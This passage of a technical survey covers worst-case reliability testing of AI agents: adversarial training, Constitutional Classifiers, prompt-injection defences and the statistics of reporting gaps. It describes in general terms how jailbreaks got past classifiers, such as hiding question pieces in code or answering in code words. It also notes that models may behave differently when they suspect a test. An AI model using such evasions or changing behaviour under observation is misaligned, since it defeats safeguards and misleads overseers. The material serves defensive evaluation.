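| Training | Search for an attack string | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any of the five attacks | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
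|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Continuous | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Latent | 9 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| Continuous plus text attacks | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| Continuous on the broader prompts | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

Continuous training did far worse than the broader method when tested with all five attacks, with an attack success rate of 88% compared with 36%. A tester who tried only the attack string would have rated it better, at 4% compared with 8%. On a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, the broader method lowered the success rate for any attack to 18%, compared with 75% and 93% for the two other methods tested.

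The comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. The strongest attack in the table uses prompts from a diffusion model, and Hu and colleagues also used a diffusion model to make their training prompts, though the training and test requests came from different collections. All five attacks also existed already, so this is a weaker test than training a new adversary against the finished defence, as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo.

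All four methods lowered compliance on XSTest by about 20 points but barely changed MMLU scores, so someone who checked only MMLU would miss this drop. The balance between robustness and compliance is adjustable, and Hu and colleagues report that their method remains as robust as the earlier ones even when its compliance is close to the original model's.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) changes the average in another way, by giving more weight to the training examples on which the attack does the most damage. This is close to using CVaR, the mean over the worst cases. The paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks with about as much computation as earlier methods. However, reweighting cannot help with kinds of prompts that are missing from the training set.

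Training a model against one kind of attack often does little to protect it against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that rank documents or rate answers. Training them against swapped words did not reliably protect them against inserted content. Training them against inserted content did, but it usually protected them less well against swapped words. The training often did not reduce these models' ordinary performance.

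### A filter around the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

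The paper's two main results come from different systems. In the first test, 405 invited people could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak in a prototype, meaning a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work, none of their 113 reports contained a method that got answers to all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and four on the hardest. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

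The second system had smaller classifiers and looser thresholds. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and added 23.7% to the computation. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. Those attacks came from a prepared set that included some designed to get past classifiers, but the system did not face months of attempts by a crowd of paid attackers. The system also refused harmless chemistry questions noticeably more often than its low average refusal rate suggests.

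The successor met both demands. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past the older design. Some hid the pieces of a forbidden question in a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in riddles or code words that looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the reply. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

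The new classifier evaluates each reply together with its prompt. To save computation, a lightweight check on the model's activations screens every exchange and passes only about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it elicits answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Extra computation, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million attack queries | Traffic refused |
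|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Activation check, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and easy to verify. The ranking for protection is less certain because the last row is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 queries. A system no better than the older design would produce at most one serious jailbreak in a test of that size about 12% of the time. The results also depend on the attackers' skill. Paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence, but experts working outside the reward scheme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

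This kind of filter covers only the subjects on its list, and it must also be implemented correctly. In the first test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one report appear to show a universal jailbreak.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Unlike a filter, a limit on the agent's actions, like the rule that blocks every refund after 30 days, doesn't have to recognise an attack to stop it. For example, if a customer asks an agent to summarise a forum thread, the software can limit the agent to reading, so text planted in the thread can't trigger a refund.

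In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences against prompt injection on five models, first with a fixed set of attacks and then with a tester that revised its attacks after seeing which ones worked. Two defences add reminders or markings to the prompt, four filter the text that tools return, and four restrict the agent's actions. The table shows the percentage of each kind of attack that succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for the defences with both figures reported.

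| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | filter | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter | filter | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| ProtectAI | filter | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DRIFT | restricted actions, plus a model that judges instructions | 2.6 | 6.4 |

With no defence, the adaptive tester succeeded 52.4% of the time. Progent, which allows only the tool calls that fit the user's request, reduced the success rate to 7.7%.

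Two other defences, CaMeL and ROPE, control where the arguments of a tool call may come from. An argument is a detail the agent fills in, such as the account that receives a payment. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if it traces back to the user, so it rejects an account number that comes from a stranger's e-mail. Ma and colleagues conclude that rewording an attack can't defeat either defence as long as its rules are right. A rule that is too permissive still lets attacks through. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences.

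On four of the five models, CaMeL also caused the largest drop in the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. DRIFT lowered that share by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and by 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI removed so much harmless text that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks.

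The losses are related to how much the user delegates. "Pay the bill in this file" lets the file determine the payee, and "do everything on my to-do list" lets outside text determine even the actions. The adaptive tester beat PIGuard 54.2% of the time on requests of the second kind, against 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly because they often allow only reading when the user hasn't named an action. This restriction also blocks some actions the user wanted.

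The tester had only six rounds of revision per target and did not know which defence it faced, so a better-informed attacker might do better against all ten, at least by finding gaps in the rules. Limits on tool calls also don't restrict what the agent says, so a planted review could still make it tell a customer something false.

### Whether greater capability closes the gap

All these remedies have drawbacks, so it would be convenient if better models made them unnecessary. Larger models are clearly better at catching attacks when trained to do so. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm rate. Larger and more varied training sets also helped.

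The results are less favourable for the models being attacked. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest was much better protected against an attack that needs heavy computation to find its string, but nearly as vulnerable as the smallest to one that needs little. Further training can make a model more vulnerable. The open model Tulu 3 went through two stages of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The low-computation attack succeeded 90% of the time after the reinforcement learning, more often than after either earlier stage.

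Ziegler and colleagues expected that a larger classifier would fail much less often but that the situation would stay much the same, since even the best models of 2022 misunderstood many things that people understand. Later models understand far more, which weakens that argument, but the measurements are still mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy improved much faster than consistency over two years of releases, and newer Claude models have not always been harder to jailbreak than older ones.

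A theoretical paper claims that for many tasks no amount of scaling can be enough. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for each task:

$$R^*=\frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here *X* is the input and *Y* the right output. *H(Y)* is the entropy of *Y*, the average number of bits needed to specify it, and *I(X;Y)* is how many of those bits the input supplies. A model sees only the input, so its reply cannot carry more information about the right output than the input does. That is a limit on information, which is different from a success rate. Suppose 99% of returns in some category qualify for a refund and nothing in a customer's message shows which ones. The message supplies no information about the right output, so the ceiling is zero, but an agent that always approves the refund is right 99% of the time.

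Majumdar proves that extra context can raise the ceiling, as when the refund agent looks up the delivery date. If the date determines the right decision, the ceiling rises from zero to 1. For arithmetic, or code with a complete specification, the ceiling is 1 from the start. Models still fail on these tasks, so the ceiling can't explain those failures. It best describes tasks like writing a poem, where the right output depends on the reader and no added context would determine it.

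Majumdar does derive a limit on success itself. If the right output is *L* tokens long, the vocabulary has *V* tokens, and any one reply can count as correct for at most *N* different right outputs, then

$$P(\text{failure})\ \ge\ \frac{H(Y)-\log_2(2N)}{L\,\log_2 V}-R^*$$

For a reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 1,660 bits. If specifying the right reply takes 100 bits and only an exact match counts, the fraction is about 0.06. The formula would then guarantee only that the failure rate is at least 6%, even if the input supplied no information, and it guarantees nothing once the input supplies more than 6% of the bits. Majumdar notes that the bound is trivial for tasks whose output is nearly fixed, which include most of the jobs a company would want an agent to do reliably.

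Another result is that the chance of an acceptable output shrinks exponentially with the output's length, assuming that every step carries at least some minimum chance of a fatal error and that later steps never correct earlier errors. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes violate the second assumption, and the same paper shows that a checker that corrects errors along the way slows the decline.

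In support of the theory, Majumdar points out that scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well short of full marks, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near 100%. Differences of taste would produce this pattern, but so would disagreement among graders. In either case, the ceiling is a property of the task, averaged over all its inputs, so it cannot reveal a single input on which a particular model always fails.

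## Checking and reporting a measured gap

A worst-case figure is usually the lowest of several measured scores, each of which is affected by chance. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 questions into twenty groups of 50, and a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. Chance moves each group's score up or down by about 4 points. The lowest of the twenty scores will be about 82% on average, so the tester will report a gap of about 8 points even though the model has none. In 39% of such tests, the lowest group will score 80% or less.

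| Groups | Questions in each | Average lowest score when every group's true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 85% |
| 20 | 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 50 | 78% |
| 20 | 200 | 86% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 88% |

The false gap widens as the number of groups grows and narrows as the groups get larger. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same argument about image datasets and tries a score based on the three worst groups. In the example of twenty groups of 50, the mean of the three lowest scores would still be only 83% or 84%. Small groups are common when testers combine attributes such as age, sex and race. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examines a diabetes dataset in which almost half of the combined groups had fewer than 25 members.

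### Separating a weak group from an unlucky one

The simplest remedy is to collect more questions, since quadrupling the number in each group halves the sampling error. If that is impractical, the tester can draw new questions only for the group that scored lowest. The new score is free of selection bias because the tester chose the group before seeing it. The tester should report the new score alone. Pooling the original 50 questions with 200 new ones would give about 88% on average if the group's true score is 90%. The second sample measures only this group, so another group could still be weaker.

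The tester can also widen the intervals to allow for having picked out the lowest group after seeing the results. If that group gets 40 of 50 questions right, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 67% to 89% and misses the true 90%. Such an interval misses the true value about 5% of the time for a group picked in advance, but far more often for the lowest of twenty. The usual correction divides the 5% error rate among the twenty groups, so each gets a 99.75% interval. For the same 40 of 50, that interval runs from 59% to 92%, which includes the true 90%.

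Many testers calculate the interval with the Wald formula, which estimates the uncertainty from the measured score itself. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that this can understate the uncertainty in small groups with very high or very low rates. For example, a group with ten right answers out of ten gets a Wald interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing groups, uses Wilson intervals for accuracy, lets the user set a minimum group size, and selects groups by both the size of the difference and the strength of the evidence for it.

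The lowest score and the strongest evidence of weakness often belong to different groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) therefore calculates bounds 1.64 standard errors above and below each group's score, and reports the group with the lowest upper bound and the group with the lowest lower bound. Suppose one group scores 8 out of 10 and another 830 out of 1,000. The small group has the lower score, but its upper bound is above 100%, so it may have no weakness. The large group's upper bound is 85%, so developers should look at it first.

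Statistical models can stabilise the scores of small groups by borrowing information from similar groups, which reduces random error but adds some bias. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) aims to minimise the average squared error over all groups. This target suits worst-case work poorly, because an estimator can do well on that average while pulling one very weak group's score towards the rest, making the group the tester wants to find look stronger than it is.

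### Unstable runs in M-GATE

The worst of several runs is also a minimum, so it needs the same check. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 language models on grammar in 30 languages. Each model judged 100 sentences per language, half of which contained an error, three times at its default temperature. Within a language, a model's best and worst runs typically differed by 22 points of accuracy, and the worst run was about 11 points below the average of the three.

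To tell instability from noise, the researchers compared the observed range with the range expected from chance, which they put at about 10 points for 100 balanced questions. The observed range was roughly double that, so they concluded that the models really do vary from run to run. They report their near-deterministic run at temperature zero as the main result and track the worst of the three runs separately.

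If anything, their chance figure is too high. A model that guesses every answer at random has a standard error of 5 points, and the best and worst of three such runs differ by 8.5 points on average. That is the largest average gap possible when answers vary independently, because a model that is sure of some answers varies less. Independent random draws therefore cannot explain a gap of 22 points. Something must have shifted many answers together within a run, such as a change on the provider's servers.

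Another possible explanation is a mix-up of scales. Burkert and colleagues state the range in accuracy but score the task mainly with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and roughly doubles differences in accuracy on a balanced test. If the reported range is actually in MCC, chance alone would produce a range of about 0.17, and most of the excess over noise would disappear. A list of the answers that changed between runs would settle the question, and they could publish one without revealing their private test sentences.

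The same benchmark shows how the choice of items can create a gap. Linguists wrote sentences to trick language models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five models got it wrong. The best model scored an MCC of 0.36 on the final set. On linguist-written sentences that nobody had selected for difficulty, a sample of the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. The low scores measure performance on known weaknesses, as the researchers intended, and are weak evidence of how the models perform on everyday text.

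Selection also lowers the scores of the models used to select the test items. When the researchers rescored each panel model's family using only sentences that qualified without counting that model's results, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the other models, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. Google's and OpenAI's scores hardly changed. Testing a second model on failures collected from a first will therefore make the first look worse by comparison than it is.

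### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key marks every correct run as a failure, so the task looks like one the agent can never do, and repeating the test does not reveal the error. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which had flawed answers or ambiguous instructions. If all 24 had counted as failures, an agent that handled every request properly would have scored 52%.

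The researchers ran their analysis on both the full set and the 26 sound tasks. Removing the faulty tasks clearly raised accuracy for the agents in general, and improved predictability and safety for almost all of them. Calibration improved most, because an agent that correctly reports high confidence looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably, probably because of how they are calculated. A task that an agent always fails still counts as perfectly consistent, and an error that lowers both accuracies in the robustness ratio largely cancels out.

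The best place to look for wrong answer keys is among tasks that several strong models fail in the same way on every run. The tester should also audit some of the passes, because a faulty key can accept a wrong answer, and auditing only the failures can only raise the score.

### Judges that miss or invent failures

If *f* is the true failure rate, *d* the share of real failures that a judge catches, and *a* the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

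$$m=d f+a(1-f)$$

Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs, and its judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The measured failure rate would be 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. In 10,000 runs the judge would flag about 109, and about nine of those would be real failures.

The tester could solve the formula for *f*, but a small error in *a* changes the answer a lot. If the tester estimated *a* at 0.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, and at 1.1% it would be negative. It is better to have a person read all 109 flagged runs. This won't find the real failure that the judge missed, and reading a random sample of the other 9,891 runs probably won't either. The tester can estimate *d* by giving the judge examples of known failures.

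Judging errors distort worst-case measures more than averages. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of runs at random, a perfect agent has a mean score of 98% but a pass^5 (the chance of five successes in a row) of 90%.

M-GATE checks automated judges on its other task, in which a model translates an English sentence into another language and back. Three language models scored how much of the meaning survived, from 1 to 5. Three professional linguists then scored 300 of these results without seeing the judges' scores. The 300 included equal numbers from four bands of the judges' scores. A random sample would have been mostly good translations and would have tested the judges very little on bad ones.

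The judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' average scores at 0.78. The judges agreed with each other more than the linguists did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since the judges may share a bias. The two averages also differed by 0.69 points on a typical item. Errors of that size largely cancel when a report compares two models over hundreds of items, but not when it singles out the worst item, which may be the one the judges misjudged most.

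### Searches that stop too early

A search that stops early can rank models in the wrong order. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples had been drawn for each request.

New targets still failing near the end of the budget are a sign that the search is unfinished. A tester who keeps attacking each target after it fails can estimate how many more would fail with a larger budget. Suppose an attacker makes 100 independent attempts on every target, and 12 targets fail exactly once. Each of those single failures is equally likely to come on any attempt, so an average of about 0.12 targets fail for the first time on the last one. If the attacker's method stays the same, this rate can only decline, so another 100 attempts per target should break at most about 12 more targets. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts may break many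 more.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. It may also behave worse, for example by taking a destructive action that it believes has no real consequences. When a model says it suspects a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did, testers can use these remarks.

Suppose an agent says it suspects a test in 300 of 1,000 test conversations, and it fails in one of those 300 and in 14 of the other 700. The overall failure rate is 1.5%, but the 2% rate among the other 700 may be the better forecast for real customers. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the conversations that raised suspicion may have been odd or easy in other ways, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

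A stronger check is a paired test, in which the tester runs each scenario twice, once as written and once without the details that mark it as artificial, such as a customer called Test User or an account with no history. Testers can also replay real conversations with the personal details changed. If the failure rates differ between versions, the tester should report the rate from the realistic version and the size of the difference. Checking a random sample of conversations after release gives the most direct comparison.

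### A report form

The form below covers the refund agent, with invented results. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Entry | Result | How the shop measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96% of requests handled correctly (95% to 97%) | 400 requests drawn at random from last month, five runs each, at the settings customers get |
| pass^5 | 88% (84% to 91%) | The same runs; 352 requests succeeded all five times |
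| Worst wording | 81% correct on all eight wordings (77% to 85%) | The same 400 requests; eight runs of the original wording all succeeded on 85% |
| Worst group | Portuguese, 90% (87% to 92%) | Lowest of ten languages in a first test with 200 requests each; the 90% comes from 500 new requests |
| Failure under search | A forbidden refund in 14 of 40 scenarios, and in 12 of 20 conversations in the worst | An attacker who knew the agent's instructions, with two weeks and $500 to adapt, then 20 conversations per scenario; three scenarios first failed after the tenth conversation |
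| Rare failures | Forbidden refunds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest conversations, at 95% confidence | 30,000 simulated conversations with honest customers and no forbidden refund |
| Proven limit | At most $200 refunded per conversation | A program outside the model enforces the limit; the shop has proved nothing about what the agent writes |
| Checks | Six wrong answer keys corrected; suspicion of a test in 3% of runs | Two people read every failure and 200 random successes |

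Every entry needs the model version and the date, since providers replace models and customers change. If the shop had not run a search, the entry should be marked "not measured", because a reader may take a missing row to mean that a search found no problems.

The 96% success rate counts wrongly refused refunds as failures, but the search counts only forbidden refunds, so the gap can't be calculated by subtracting one result from the other. When only forbidden refunds count as failures, the agent succeeds in more than 99.99% of honest conversations and in 40% of conversations in the worst scenario under attack, a gap of about 60 percentage points. Three scenarios failed late in the search, which suggests that a longer search would find more failures.

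### Combining probability with severity

The form shows how often the agent fails, and the shop also needs to know what each failure would cost. The standard method multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by its cost and adds up the results. Suppose the shop's best estimates for 100,000 conversations are these:

| Failure | Probability per conversation | Cost of each | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
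| Request handled wrongly | 4% | $10 | $40,000 |
| Forbidden refund | 1 in 10,000 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Agent sends the customer database to a stranger | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |

The rarest failure accounts for more than 80% of the expected cost, though it would not affect the mean score. The sum also doesn't show that a single leak could bankrupt the shop, even though the shop would get through 100,000 conversations without one about 90% of the time. A failure that the shop could not survive therefore needs its own maximum probability, whatever the total expected cost. Aviation regulators, for example, aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

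Rabanser and colleagues use the same multiplication for their safety score, which is 1 minus the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the average severity when it does. A language model rates the severity of each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. One high-severity violation therefore counts the same as four low-severity ones, which is far too little if the agent deleted a database. The researchers also publish the number of violations at each severity, which is more useful for a decision than the score.

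Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a hard constraint, so a gain elsewhere cannot make up for a loss in safety. Suppose they had instead included it as a fourth equal part, and an agent scored 0.80 on each of the other three and 0.99 on safety. If a new version committed severe violations in 10% of runs instead of 1%, its safety score would fall to 0.90. A rise in consistency from 0.80 to 0.89 would cancel this out, and the overall score would not change.

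Tests can rarely measure the probabilities that these calculations need for the worst failures. The shop's 30,000 clean conversations put the chance of a database leak below 1 in 10,000, but that limit is a hundred times the shop's estimate in the table. At that limit, the expected cost of leaks alone would be $200 per conversation. The test is therefore far too small to justify giving the agent access to the database.

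An attacker changes the calculation again, because someone who finds a method that works will repeat it. In the form's worst scenario, an attacker who collects $200 in 12 of 20 conversations takes an average of $120 per conversation, and the total depends on how many conversations the attacker can hold before the shop notices. The shop can limit that total by capping refunds per account. It can also make a leak less severe, without estimating its probability, by letting the agent read only the logged-in customer's records.
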